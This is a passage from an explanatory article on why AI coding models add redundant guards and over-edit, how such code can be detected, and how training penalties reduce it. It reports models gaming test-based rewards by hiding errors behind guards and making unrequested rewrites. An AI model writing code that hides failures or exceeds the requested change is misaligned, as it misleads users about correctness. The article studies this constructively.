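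| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

The growth figures are hard to compare, because a step is a whole new feature for the agents and a sampled code change for the repositories. The difference in verbosity itself is more convincing, since only 18 of the 473 repositories are as verbose as the average agent program.

A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid reduced verbosity by about 28% to 36%, depending on the model, but in most cases the code still deteriorated from one checkpoint to the next. The prompt also lowered the share of checkpoints solved by 2.4 percentage points on average.

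Most of the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which nearly doubled, while the density of lines matching the wasteful patterns hardly changed. Repeatedly extending code therefore seems to increase duplication, but not necessarily the density of guards.

### Why a guard pays

Many programmers suspect that models add these guards because they are trained on tests. In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that something in reinforcement learning had left models "mortally terrified of exceptions". Under this explanation, a model loses its reward if its code crashes and fails the test, but a redundant guard lowers the reward little or not at all.

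Suppose a guard turns a failing run into a passing one with probability q, and a passing run into a failing one with probability h. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the guard changes the expected reward by

$$\Delta = q - h$$

If the guard never breaks anything, h is zero, and the guard raises the expected reward however small q is. For example, if programs pass 60% of the time without a guard and 62% with one, and half the programs in a large GRPO group have the guard, the group's mean reward is 0.61 and its standard deviation is about 0.49. Programs with the guard then have an average advantage of about +0.02, and those without it about −0.02. This difference is tiny compared with the sampling noise in a single group, but on average it favours the guard in every update, and nothing in the reward offsets it.

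A guard that can never fire has a q of zero, so this reward neither encourages nor discourages it on average. The arithmetic therefore explains redundant guards only if the policy can't distinguish, while writing, the guards that will matter from those that won't. If one guard in fifty rescues a run and the policy can't distinguish it from the others, writing all fifty gets the most reward.

Models seem to be bad at telling necessary precautions from unnecessary ones. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 pairs of repository tasks in which the two versions differ by a single fact. In a quarter of the pairs, the fact shows that some failure can't happen, for instance because the type system excludes the bad input, so a guard against that failure is unnecessary. Averaged over eight models, agents added such guards in 39.2% of runs without the fact and 30.2% with it. Across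 all kinds of precaution, including repeated tests and needless backups, the rate with the fact present ranged from 11.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7% for Claude Opus 5. Of the runs with an unnecessary precaution, 92.7% passed their tests, so a reward based on those tests would hardly have discouraged it.

The assumption that guards have no downside is nearly true for running time. *Exceptional Behaviors* (2026) notes that a Python `try` block adds very little running time when no exception is raised. But a guard can also make a program fail a test. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) uses tests that check whether a program handles exceptional conditions as intended. If a test requires `item_price` to raise an error for an unknown item, the version that returns 0 fails. With enough such tests, h exceeds q and the handler no longer increases the expected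 reward. The hypothesis therefore predicts that policies trained with more of these tests will hide fewer errors, which would be fairly easy to check.

On the repair benchmark, asking models for less extra code raised the pass rate in most settings, which is also a reason to doubt that extra code is harmless. This may be because the extra code includes rewrites, which can easily break something, as well as guards. Models may also have learned to add code when writing new programs, where a guard is more likely to help, and carried the habit over to repairs, where the code was already nearly right.

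### Other explanations

**Training data.** The human-written code that models first imitate also contains needless guards, but the human repositories were less than half as verbose as the agents' programs, and the human patches were usually shorter. Imitating typical human code should therefore produce less unnecessary code than we see. Later models could also be learning the habit from model-written code in their training data, though Orlanski and colleagues found that median verbosity had risen by only 0.002 since January 2024 in the 321 repositories with enough history. Developers also train models on selected and machine-written examples, whose style outsiders can't inspect.

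Models are also trained on people's ratings of their answers, and they may learn to write unnecessary code because raters mistake a pile of checks for care. Luo and colleagues had 20 developers rate 800 successful runs. Runs with unnecessary precautions averaged 2.58 out of 5, against 3.85 for the others. The developers would have accepted the output unchanged in 38% of the runs with unnecessary precautions and 78% of the others. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because these developers judged maintainability, running time and the corrections needed, whereas a rater who compares two chatbot answers in a few minutes may have much less to go on.

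Kadam describes two ways training can favour long answers. Reward models trained on human preferences tend to score longer answers higher. Basic GRPO also averages each answer's update over its tokens, so a long wrong answer is penalised less per token than a short one. But the same averaging favours short answers among those that pass, so it may not make working programs longer. No study has directly tested how either effect changes code quality, and it is unknown whether long reasoning leads to long code.

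**Robust code by default.** Zhu and colleagues suggest that models treat a request for a repair as a request for a robust solution. The extra clause supports this, since adding those few words removed about a third of the excess. The models could evidently make smaller repairs but didn't do so by default. Training on tests could have created this default, so the two explanations are compatible.

Differences between models don't establish the cause either. If training on tests were the only cause, models should write more unnecessary code as developers increase that training. The growing length of patches fits this explanation, but on the repair benchmark the excess fell from 0.278 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.101 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which presumably had far more of this training. The details of the training must matter, and the companies don't publish enough of them to compare.

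The missing experiment is to train a model on tests alone, count its redundant guards before and after, and repeat the training with tests that also require the right errors. Zhu and colleagues came closest. Their small model still made bulky repairs after training for correctness only, but their comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it can't show whether training made the repairs bulkier. None of these studies measures q, the share of training runs that a guard rescues. For now, the test-based explanation is plausible for guards. It explains less about duplicated code, though tests don't penalise copying either.

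### Where a guard belongs

Guards can still be useful for data from outside a program, such as a web form, a file or another company's server. Such data can be wrong in ways that type checkers can't catch and test authors didn't foresee. In the `absolute` function from the first section, a check that `x` is a number is redundant if a type checker has verified every caller, but useful if `x` comes from a web form, because the value may well be text despite the type hint.

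What the guard does next matters as well. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* makes the case for guards that raise an error. An explicit error stops a failure from surfacing somewhere else, where it would be hard to diagnose, and lets the calling code decide how to respond. For the shop, that means a version of `item_price` that reports an unknown item or a lost connection instead of inventing a price:

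```python
def item_price(db, item_id):
    row = db.execute(
        "SELECT price FROM items WHERE id = ?", (item_id,)
    ).fetchone()
    if row is None:
        raise KeyError(f"no item with id {item_id}")
    return row[0]
```

If the connection fails, the database library's own error reaches the caller, so this version needs no handler for it. The remaining check is useful because customers can follow old links to items that the shop has deleted. But if no test covers a missing item, the tests also pass without the check, so by that measure it is as unnecessary as the handler that returned 0.

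## How can a program detect unnecessary code?

Whether code is unnecessary depends on the requirement. A piece of a program is *unnecessary relative to a requirement R* if the program still satisfies R without it. For example, the shop's `item_price` function would pass its tests without its check for missing items, but the shop needs that check. R can be a type checker's result, a set of tests, a specification or the smallest patch that works.

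This function computes the cost of an order in pence. It has 15 lines, and four of its parts look removable.

```python
def order_total(prices: list[int], quantity: int) -> int:
    """Return the cost in pence of `quantity` of each item."""
    currency = "GBP"
    if prices is None:
        return 0
    if quantity < 1:
        raise ValueError("quantity must be at least 1")
    subtotal = 0
    for price in prices:
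        subtotal += price
    try:
        total = subtotal * quantity
    except TypeError:
        total = 0
    return total
```

Nothing reads `currency`. The type hint declares `prices` as a list, so it should never be `None`. Multiplying two whole numbers can't raise a `TypeError`, so the handler never runs. The check on `quantity` rejects orders for zero or fewer items, but neither of the function's two tests includes such an order. One checks that two each of items priced 250 and 100 total 700, and the other checks that an empty list gives 0.

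The check on `quantity` is necessary because without it, an order for −2 of each of those items would cost −700 pence, and the shop would owe the customer money. A good detector should report the other three parts but not this check.

### Tracing paths through the code

A compiler can represent a function as a graph, with an arrow from each statement to every statement that might run next. A statement is unreachable if no path from the start leads to it. The usual example is a line after a `return`.

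The compiler finds useless assignments by working backwards through the code. A variable is *live* at a given point if some path from that point reads it before overwriting it. If a variable isn't live after an assignment, the assignment does nothing. `currency` isn't live after its assignment, so the analysis reports that assignment. It doesn't report `total = 0` in the handler, because `return total` reads the value. Many compilers include this analysis, and linters provide it for Python.

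It is fast, but it usually assumes that every condition could turn out either way, so it treats both outcomes of `prices is None` and of `quantity * quantity < 0` as possible. *DCE-LLM* (2025), which uses language models to find dead code, describes unreachable code that compilers and code editors miss, and reports dead code in over 45.3% of the Java code in CodeNet, a large public dataset. A language model may detect more of this code than a compiler does, but its answer is a prediction, so a reward based on it would again depend on another model's judgement.

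The analysis can also flag code that the program needs. In `receipt = send_receipt(order)`, the variable may never be used, but deleting the whole line would stop the shop from sending receipts. An import that looks unused may register a plug-in when the module loads. A web framework may call a function by name even if no code in the project calls it.

### Ruling out values with types

Detecting that the check for `None` is unnecessary requires information about values, and type checkers have some of it. A type checker tracks the types that a variable could have at each line, and *narrows* them after every condition. `prices` starts as a list of whole numbers. Inside the branch for `prices is None`, `prices` would have to be both a list and `None`, which is impossible, so the branch can never run.

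Mypy works this out but doesn't report it by default. Mypy's command-line documentation lists four settings that help.

| Setting | What mypy then reports | On in strict mode? |
|---|---|---|
| `--warn-unreachable` | Code that narrowing has ruled out | No |
| `--strict-equality-for-none` | Comparing a value with `None` when it can't be `None` | No |
| `--warn-redundant-casts` | Casts that change nothing | Yes |
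| `--warn-unused-ignores` | Suppression comments on lines without an error | Yes |

Turning on strict mode is therefore not enough to find needless guards. With `--warn-unreachable`, mypy reports the `return 0` under the `None` check. If the branch raised an error instead, mypy would not report it, because it exempts unreachable statements that raise errors or stop the program. The exemption is meant to prevent spurious warnings, but it also means that mypy misses needless guards containing such statements, although these guards don't hide failures. The setting for `None` checks the comparison rather than the branch, so it should report both versions.

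The Python type checker Pyright has separate rules for unnecessary comparisons, casts and `isinstance` calls (which test a value's type at run time). Pyrefly, another Python type checker, lists all three rules in its guide for people switching from Pyright. The forum thread *Report unnecessary (always True) assertions* quotes a report in which Pyright flags an `isinstance` call in a project's test code because the value "is always an instance" of the class.

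The typescript-eslint rule *no-unnecessary-condition* reports any condition whose type makes it always true or always false. JavaScript treats every array as true, even an empty one, so the rule reports `if (items)` when `items` is an array. It accepts `if (items.length)` because the length may be zero. The rule needs TypeScript's strict null checks, because without them TypeScript drops `null` and `undefined` from its types and the rule can't determine which values might be missing.

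All these reports are only as good as the types. By default, TypeScript assumes that reading from an array always returns an element:

```typescript
const prices: number[] = [];
const first = prices[0];
if (first != null) {            // reported as unnecessary
  console.log(first.toFixed(2));
}
```

The array is empty, so `first` is `undefined`, and the program would crash without the check. The rule's documentation lists this case as a known false positive. TypeScript's `noUncheckedIndexedAccess` option fixes it by adding `undefined` to the type, but typescript-eslint describes the option as often unwieldy in real projects. The rule can also be wrong when a function changes a variable. If the program sets a variable to `false` and then calls a function that may set it to `true`, TypeScript still treats the variable as `false`, so the rule reports a later check of it as unnecessary.

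Data from outside the program causes the same problem in Python. If `prices` comes from a web request with a missing field, it can be `None` despite its type hint, and mypy will still report the check as redundant. Some TypeScript projects check at run time that values match their declared types. This is partly why typescript-eslint leaves its rule for such checks off by default.

Types don't help with the rest of `order_total`. Zero and −2 are both valid values of type `int`, so the type checker can't determine whether the check on `quantity` is necessary. Python's types don't record exceptions, so it doesn't report the useless handler either.

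### Looking at the callers

Some guards are redundant because the function's callers already rule out the case being checked. *Unreachable Defensive Guard*, an entry on a personal site about flaws in AI-written code, describes a Python helper that returns 0 if a text's length is zero or less. The helper's only caller has already rejected empty texts, so the condition is never true, but the length's type, `int`, still allows zero and negative values.

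CodeQL's *Unneeded defensive code* query looks for unnecessary checks in JavaScript. In its main example, the function `cleanupLater` takes a delay and a callback (a function to run afterwards) and checks that the callback exists before calling it. The only caller always supplies one, so the query reports the check.

A tool's report that a check is unnecessary holds only for the callers that the tool can see. An example in CodeQL's documentation shows this by accident. The corrected version removes the check, but the call printed below it also omits the delay argument. The callback is therefore passed as the delay, the callback parameter is undefined, and the program crashes at the line that the check protected. The omission is presumably a typo, but a programmer could make the same mistake in a real project. A published library may also have callers that its developers never see. CodeQL's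 documentation suggests that programmers consider whether such a check is worth keeping, and *Unreachable Defensive Guard* advises caution with public functions and with guards added after a real failure.

### Deleting code and running the tests again

The most direct method is to delete a piece of code, run the checks again and keep the deletion if they pass. This doesn't require working out why the code is there. For a short function, a script can try deleting each statement in turn. The script should work on the syntax tree so that it can remove an exception handler and keep the code inside the `try`.

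For longer programs there is *delta debugging*, which Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, describe as a way to shrink an input that crashes a program. To shrink code, we reverse the test and look for a smaller program that still passes its checks. (Zeller, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, an earlier version of the article, reverses the test too, to find which of 31 compiler options prevent a crash.) The algorithm divides the program into pieces, such as statements, and sorts the pieces into two groups. It then repeats these steps:

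1. Run the checks on each group by itself. If one passes, discard everything else and start again with that group split in two.
2. If none passes, run the checks on the program without each group in turn. If it passes without some group, delete that group and go back to step 1 with the remaining groups, splitting again if only one is left.
3. If no deletion passes either, split the program into twice as many groups, up to one piece per group, and go back to step 1.
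4. Stop when every group is a single piece and no deletion passes.

When the algorithm finishes, it has tried deleting each remaining piece on its own, and the checks failed every time. The result is *1-minimal*, which means that no single piece can be deleted, but it may still contain pieces that could be deleted together. For example, if a program adds 1 to `subtotal` and later subtracts it again, deleting either line alone changes the answer, so both lines stay even though the program doesn't need them.

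Finding the smallest program would require testing every combination of pieces. With n pieces there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is over a million for n = 20. Delta debugging takes at most n² + 3n runs, or 460 for 20 pieces. If a single piece is enough to pass, delta debugging can take as few as 2 log₂ n runs, or about nine for 20 pieces.

In one of Zeller's cases, the algorithm cut a C program that crashed a compiler from 755 characters to 77. The first two runs removed three quarters of the text, but removing another 111 characters took 731 more runs. A model's working code is mostly necessary, so a search for unnecessary code will rarely make such quick early gains. Zeller deleted single characters, and many of those deletions left text that wasn't valid C. Deleting whole statements avoids much of this wasted effort.

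With the two tests as the only requirement, `order_total` shrinks to this:

```python
def order_total(prices, quantity):
    subtotal = 0
    for price in prices:
        subtotal += price
    total = subtotal * quantity
    return total
```

All four suspicious parts are gone, along with the only protection against negative orders. The type hints and the description are gone too, because the tests pass without them. A trainer can keep the hints by running a strict type checker alongside the tests, but has to exempt descriptions and comments explicitly.

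One more test, requiring an error for a quantity of 0, would have saved the check on `quantity`. Test coverage can't replace that test, because it can't distinguish a case that nobody tested from one that can't happen. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which inserts bugs into working programs and asks models to repair them, has an optional gate that excludes any line that no test executes. A similar gate on deletions would protect the check on `quantity`, because no test reaches its `raise` statement, but it would also protect the `None` branch and the handler, which no test reaches either.

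Even tests that execute every line can miss a mistake. The benchmark's released tasks have an estimated 1.85% rate of patches that pass the tests but are wrong. A deletion search tries many versions of each program, so it has many chances to find a wrong version that passes the tests.

Tests can also make useless code look necessary. *Unreachable Defensive Guard* describes a project whose production code contained type checks to handle the mock objects (simple stand-ins for real ones) used in its tests. A deletion search would keep these checks because removing them would break the tests, even though real callers never needed them.

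The result also depends on the order in which the search tries deletions. One of the web pages that Zeller shrank contained several menus, and the algorithm kept only one, because one was enough to crash the browser. Suppose both `order_total` and the function that calls it reject a quantity of zero, and a test of the whole shop requires the rejection. The test still passes if either check is deleted, but not if both are, so the search keeps whichever it tries to delete last. To keep the check nearest the web form, the trainer can make the search try deletions in the inner functions first. The order should also stay fixed, so that a program gets the same result every time.

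Stricter requirements leave less to delete. In another of Zeller's experiments, 3 characters were enough to crash a text formatter, but when the crash also had to happen in the same place as the original one, the smallest input the algorithm found had 393 characters. Zeller notes that a complete comparison of behaviour would make almost all of the original input necessary. Similarly, if tests check only a program's results, a cache looks unnecessary because the program gives the same answers without it, just more slowly. Tests that also checked running time, memory use and the exact text of every log message would leave very little to delete.

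### Deleting code and proving the program again

A verifier can replace the tests in the same procedure. To keep the proof short, this Dafny version of the function receives the subtotal instead of the list:

```dafny
method OrderTotal(subtotal: int, quantity: int) returns (total: int)
  requires 1 <= quantity
  ensures total == subtotal * quantity
{
  if quantity < 1 { return 0; }
  total := subtotal * quantity;
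}
```

Dafny still verifies the method without the `if` line, so the check is unnecessary relative to this specification. This result covers every input the specification allows, unlike the result from the two tests. Removing the check doesn't let quantities below 1 through, because the precondition makes Dafny require a proof at every call that the quantity is at least 1. A caller that reads the number from a web form therefore has to check it before calling the method.

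Now suppose the specification has no precondition and describes both cases:

```dafny
  ensures quantity < 1 ==> total == 0
  ensures quantity >= 1 ==> total == subtotal * quantity
```

The code is the same, but under the changed requirement, deleting the `if` line makes verification fail, because a subtotal of 350 and a quantity of −2 would give −700.

A weak specification, like weak tests, makes necessary code look removable. The incomplete specification for `Sort` in an earlier section would let a search replace the whole sorting algorithm with code that returns an empty list. Dafny specifications of this kind also don't cover speed, so code that exists only to save time looks unnecessary. The search can also keep unnecessary code if the solver runs out of time on the shorter program.

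The same test can be applied to proof annotations. Removing one can't change what the program does, so the test only has to check whether the proof still works. In `Find`, the array search from the first section, the proof needs the invariant that no earlier element equals `x`, but probably doesn't need an assertion that merely repeats it.

Ma and colleagues used DafnyBench annotations as hidden probes, and the verifier could prove about two thirds of them without help, so redundant annotations may be common. Some of these may still be needed, because a fact that the solver can prove by itself may help it find a longer proof in time. A proof that barely succeeds without an annotation may also fail after a solver update. A program should therefore repeat the proof with several random seeds before counting an annotation as unnecessary. With 30 annotations and ten seconds per proof, testing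 every annotation takes five minutes with one seed and 25 minutes with five.

### Comparing with a known minimal patch

Suppose a developer typed `-=` instead of `+=` in the short version of `order_total` and asked a model to fix it. The smallest repair changes one token. If the model returned the 15-line version, comparing it with that repair would show all the additions without running any code. Zhu and colleagues use excess edit distance, which is based on this idea.

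By this standard, even the useful check on `quantity` is an excess edit. The developer asked for something else, and someone now has to review the addition. The comparison can't tell useful additions from useless ones.

The comparison also doesn't penalise unnecessary code that was already in the file. If the original file contained `currency`, removing it would count as an extra change. The comparison needs a reference patch, which is available when researchers insert the bugs themselves but not for most real requests.

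Even then, the reference isn't always the smallest repair. Zhu and colleagues trained models with several methods and tested them on new kinds of bug, and 8.5% of the correct repairs changed fewer tokens than the reference did. A valid alternative, such as replacing the loop with `sum(prices)`, can also count as excess.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* reduces this problem by combining the comparison with deletion. For each inserted bug, a script takes the reference repair, replaces the part that fixes this bug with the model's nearby edits, and runs the tests. If the tests pass, the script looks for the smallest subset of those edited lines that still passes. The model's *precision* is the share of its edited lines that belong to these smallest subsets, with an allowance of a line or two per bug for repairs that differ from the reference. A model that edits ten lines to repair two one-line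 bugs has a precision of 20%.

On the benchmark's single-line bugs, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on almost the same share of programs, 76.1% and 75.7%. But precision was 39.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex and 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though the prompt asked both for minimal edits.

The number of combinations also limits what the benchmark can test. Before accepting a multi-line bug, its pipeline checks that no partial repair passes the tests. It tries every partial repair for bugs of up to four lines. Its largest bugs can have 30 lines and over a billion possible partial repairs, so for these it tries only repairs that restore a single line.

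### Why no method can find everything

Each of these methods misses some unnecessary code or reports code that the program needs. Better engineering can reduce the errors, but it can't remove them all. Consider a program with two steps:

```python
simulate(other_program)
print("finished")
```

A two-line program might run another program on its first line and print a message on its second. Deleting the second line changes the output only if the other program stops, because otherwise the message is never printed. We could therefore use a detector that was always right about unnecessary code to determine whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

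Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. "Returns the right total for every order" is such a property. A line is unnecessary for that requirement if the program still meets it without the line, so no algorithm can decide correctly in every case whether a line is unnecessary.

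Practical methods solve easier versions of the problem. Tests run the program on a limited number of inputs, usually with a time limit. Compilers and type checkers analyse simplified descriptions of the program, so they can always finish. A verifier works on the full problem but sometimes stops without an answer, and comparing the code with a known patch checks only the text.

### Types that record failure

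Types could supply some of the missing information. The blog post *Expressive Type System is Savior of LLM* (2025) suggests training models in languages such as Rust and Lean, whose types can record whether a call can fail. It says models write needless error handlers because they are uncertain where errors can occur, and lose whatever they have worked out when a new session begins. If the types showed that a call cannot fail, a model could safely leave out the handler, and a type checker could detect any needless handlers that remained so that the trainer could penalise them.

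In Rust, the shop could divide the work between two functions:

```rust
fn parse_quantity(text: &str) -> Result<Quantity, OrderError>
fn order_total(prices: &[i64], quantity: Quantity) -> i64
```

`parse_quantity` returns a `Result`, which holds either a valid quantity or an error, so its caller has to handle both. If `parse_quantity` is the only way to create a `Quantity`, and it accepts only numbers of at least 1, then `order_total` doesn't need to check the quantity again. It doesn't need a null check either, because the list of prices can't be null. `order_total` returns a plain number, so code that tries to handle an error result from it doesn't compile.

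A compiler can detect some redundant guards by looking up whether a call's type allows failure, even though whether the call will ever fail is undecidable in general. Similarly, Java requires methods to declare some exceptions, and its compiler rejects a handler for one of these if nothing in the `try` block can throw it. However, it accepts a handler for the catch-all type `Exception`, so a model could avoid the check by always writing that one.

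*Good Software Doesn’t Double Check*, another blog post, makes a related case for strict types in code written by agents. In its example, an agent checks that a settings file has a certain section, that the section contains a height, and that the height is a whole number. If every function repeats such checks, later edits can make them inconsistent, so that a value one function accepts fails in another. Checking the settings once and storing them in a typed object avoids this.

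A function's return type doesn't reliably show whether a call can fail. A Rust function may return a `Result` even though it can't fail on the inputs a particular program gives it. The error check is then unnecessary, but the compiler still requires it. A Rust program can also crash when it reads past the end of an array or divides by zero, and the return type doesn't show either risk.

Lean's types can go further and require a proof that the quantity is at least 1. Lean can check a proof mechanically, but someone has to find it first. Without a proof, deciding whether the guard is redundant is as hard as before. Richer types therefore leave the work of finding a proof to whoever writes them, which in training may be the model itself.

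The proposal is plausible, but the post is very short and reports no experiment. Information alone may not be enough, since agents in the study by Luo and colleagues often added needless guards even when the task showed that the failure was impossible. The larger benefit of richer types may be that they give the trainer a reliable basis for penalising such guards.

### The five tests compared

The table treats the type checker's and CodeQL's reports as one test, since both rule out values without running the program.

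| Test | Requirement | What it reports in `order_total` | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler analysis | Same behaviour on every path in the graph | `currency` | One fast pass | Misses branches that only the values rule out |
| Types and callers | Declared types and known callers | The `None` check | One analysis of the project | Reports needed checks when a type is wrong or a caller is unknown |
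| Deletion | The tests | All four parts | Up to n² + 3n test runs | Reports checks that no test exercises |
| Verification | The specification | All four parts, if callers must pass a positive quantity | One proof per deletion, plus writing the specification | Reports code whose purpose the specification omits, such as speed |
| Minimal patch | The smallest known change | All four parts, if the model added them | One comparison, but only with a known patch | Reports valid alternative repairs and misses older code |

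## How should unnecessary code be penalised, and does it work?

If unnecessary code can be detected, a trainer can reduce the model's reward for writing it, but it is hard to choose how much. A weak penalty may have no effect, and a strong one can give a small edit that fails a higher score than a large edit that works. Researchers have mostly tested these penalties on repairs, because the size of an edit is easy to measure.

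### The price of an extra token

After measuring how much models over-edit, Zhu and colleagues trained some to edit less. Their reward depends on the excess edit distance E, the size of the model's edit minus the size of the reference repair:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.1 - E & \text{if the repair passes its tests} \\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails or doesn't parse} \end{cases}$$

Here is how the reward scores four repairs of a 100-token function with one wrong token.

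| Repair | Excess | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the token | 0 | +0.10 |
| Fixes it and adds 10 tokens | 0.09 | +0.01 |
| Fixes it and adds 50 tokens | 0.33 | −0.23 |
| Fails the tests | – | −0.20 |

The repair with 50 extra tokens works but scores below the one that fails. A working repair scores below the failing one whenever its excess is above 0.3, which in this function means about 44 extra tokens, or roughly four lines.

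The reward also determines how much more often a larger edit must pass to match the expected reward of a minimal repair. A minimal repair that passes with probability p has an expected reward of 0.3p − 0.2, and a rewrite with excess E that passes with probability q has an expected reward of (0.3 − E)q − 0.2. A rewrite with an excess of 0.15 must therefore be twice as likely to pass to have the same expected reward. If the excess is above 0.3, a rewrite that always passes has a lower expected reward than a minimal repair that always fails.

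That is defensible for this training data because a script inserted every fault, so a tiny repair always exists. With an ordinary bug, a large repair may be the only working one the policy finds. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts fail and the other works with an excess of 0.33. Zhu and colleagues describe subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which gives the working repair an advantage of only −0.03. With the division, its advantage would be −3.87, and training would strongly discourage the only repair that works.

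A harsh ranking doesn't always hurt correctness, though. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B to write fast solutions to programming-contest problems. One of their rewards treated a correct but slow program the same as a wrong one. With this reward, the model solved 46.2% of the test problems, compared with 46.9% after training for correctness alone on the same enlarged set of tests. The share of solutions that were both correct and in the faster half of human submissions rose from 20.6% to 31.3%. Another reward, a weighted sum that gave wrong programs some credit for speed, lowered correctness to 35.8%.

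For repairs, capping the penalty seems safer than either extreme. If the penalty could never exceed 0.25, every working repair would score at least −0.15, which is higher than any failure. The reward would still favour smaller edits until the penalty reached the cap.

### Did the repairs get smaller?

Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 4,141 programs, each with one to ten inserted faults. They compared reinforcement learning with three other methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the reference repairs. A filtered version trains it to imitate its own passing repairs with the smallest edits. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of passing repairs and trains the model to favour the one with the smaller edit.

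The main test used 20 kinds of fault that were absent from training. The untrained model scored 32.6% on LiveCodeBench, which measures general programming ability.

| Method | Passed, familiar faults | Passed, new faults | Excess, new faults | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
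| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced the smallest edits, but mostly because the model learned to undo the particular faults it had seen in training. It failed to repair more than half of the new faults, and excess editing was measured only on repairs that passed. Repairs passed almost equally often after preference training and reinforcement learning, but those after reinforcement learning had little more than half as much excess editing. Reinforcement learning was also the only method that didn't lower general programming ability.

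Reinforcement learning used 16 samples per program, while the filtered and preference methods used eight. The extra samples don't explain its advantage, because a reinforcement learning run with eight samples had an even lower excess (0.030) and passed 76.3% of the tests. The training also takes fairly little compute. A hundred steps took about three hours on eight A100 processors, and training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model gave nearly the same result. Zhu and colleagues infer that editing less is more a preference the model can pick up easily than a new skill.

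They also varied the reward.

| Reward | Passed, new faults | Excess | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit size and complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |
| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

The edit penalty cut the excess by almost three quarters compared with rewarding correctness alone. The pass rate was higher too, but by only 19 problems out of 400, which could be chance.

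The edit-only result is puzzling because returning the faulty program unchanged gives the smallest possible edit, so rewarding only small edits should teach the policy to do nothing. Zhu and colleagues say that correct solutions in this data are the ones with minimal edits, but leaving the program unchanged is a smaller edit still. Perhaps this run kept the −0.2 penalty for failures. The complexity result is stranger, since penalising complexity led to more of it than ignoring it did. Zhu and colleagues say the measure is too coarse for local repairs, but that doesn't explain the increase, and a single run is weak evidence.

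The ablation doesn't show whether correctness-only training made the repairs bulkier than before, because it leaves out the untrained model. The closest substitute is a separate experiment with exactly one fault per program. The untrained model passed 74.5% of the time in that experiment, with an excess of 0.089, and reinforcement learning with the edit penalty improved these figures to 75.3% and 0.024. The excess of 0.189 after correctness-only training comes from the main test, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.089. The excess after training with the full reward was also about twice as high in the main test as in the one-fault test (0.050 against 0.024), so the harder setting could account for the whole difference.

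The models also made smaller edits when repairing real bugs in Java, a language absent from this training, on the Defects4J bugs that affect a single method. The 4-billion-parameter model's average repair shrank from 51.9 edited tokens to 35.3, and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 40.3 to 34.5. Pass rates fell only slightly, from 7.4% to 7.0% and from 14.9% to 14.5% respectively. Few repairs passed, so the averages are based on a small number of them.

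### Measuring against the group

A reward that needs the reference repair is hard to use outside such experiments. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a reference by comparing the model's repairs with one another. The model first inserted bugs into correct programs, and was then trained to repair the four most varied faulty versions of each.

A repair's edit cost d is the number of lines it changes, divided by the length of the faulty program. Among the passing repairs in a group, the trainer standardises the costs and squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1:

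$$P_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}}, \qquad z_i = \frac{d_i - \text{mean}(d)}{\text{std}(d)}$$

A passing repair earns 1 − βP and a failing one earns 0. The size penalty applies only if the group's pass rate reaches a threshold α. In the main Python run, α was 0.8 and β was 0.05, so the penalty applied only when at least seven of the eight repairs passed, and it reduced a passing repair's reward by at most a twentieth.

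The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on Python and Verilog, a hardware description language. A repair is "minimal" if it passes and changes no more than the reference does.

| Training | Python, passed | Python, minimal | Verilog, passed | Verilog, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| None, but the prompt asks for minimal changes | 87.2% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 38.0% |
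| Correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Correctness and edit size | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

These figures supply the comparison missing from Zhu and colleagues' work. Training on tests alone raised the pass rate but also made the edits larger, drastically so in Verilog. This supports the suspicion that test-based rewards encourage over-editing, though not necessarily by adding guards. In the published example, a 20-line function rounds numbers given as strings, but two of its lines have their rounding directions swapped. The model trained on tests alone replaced the function with ten lines that no longer handle an empty string and round some negative numbers wrongly. The model trained with the penalty changed only the two faulty lines. A penalty on program length would have favoured the faulty rewrite because it is shorter.

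The smaller edits also save time. Some coding tools speed up generation by using the original code as a draft and checking several tokens of it at once. With this technique, the Verilog model ran about 15% faster after edit-aware training and 35% slower after correctness-only training.

For the 3-billion-parameter model, the Python pass rate was slightly lower with the penalty than without it (79.1% against 80.5%), but the share of minimal repairs rose from 34.3% to 68.0%.

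### Measuring against the developer

Feature requests have no minimal patch, and the right amount of change varies widely between them. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) scales the penalty by how much the human developer changed for the same request. The tasks come from real changes to Rust projects. A language model first rewrote each original function, and the policy then had to make the developer's change to the rewritten version. The study began with the observation that open models tend to edit other models' code more than their own. Each of four open models edited code from four other models, and the pattern held in 14 of the 16 pairings.

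If an edit changes c characters on l lines, its magnitude is D = (c + 1)(l + 1). With D for the policy's edit and D_dev for the developer's, the reward is a product:

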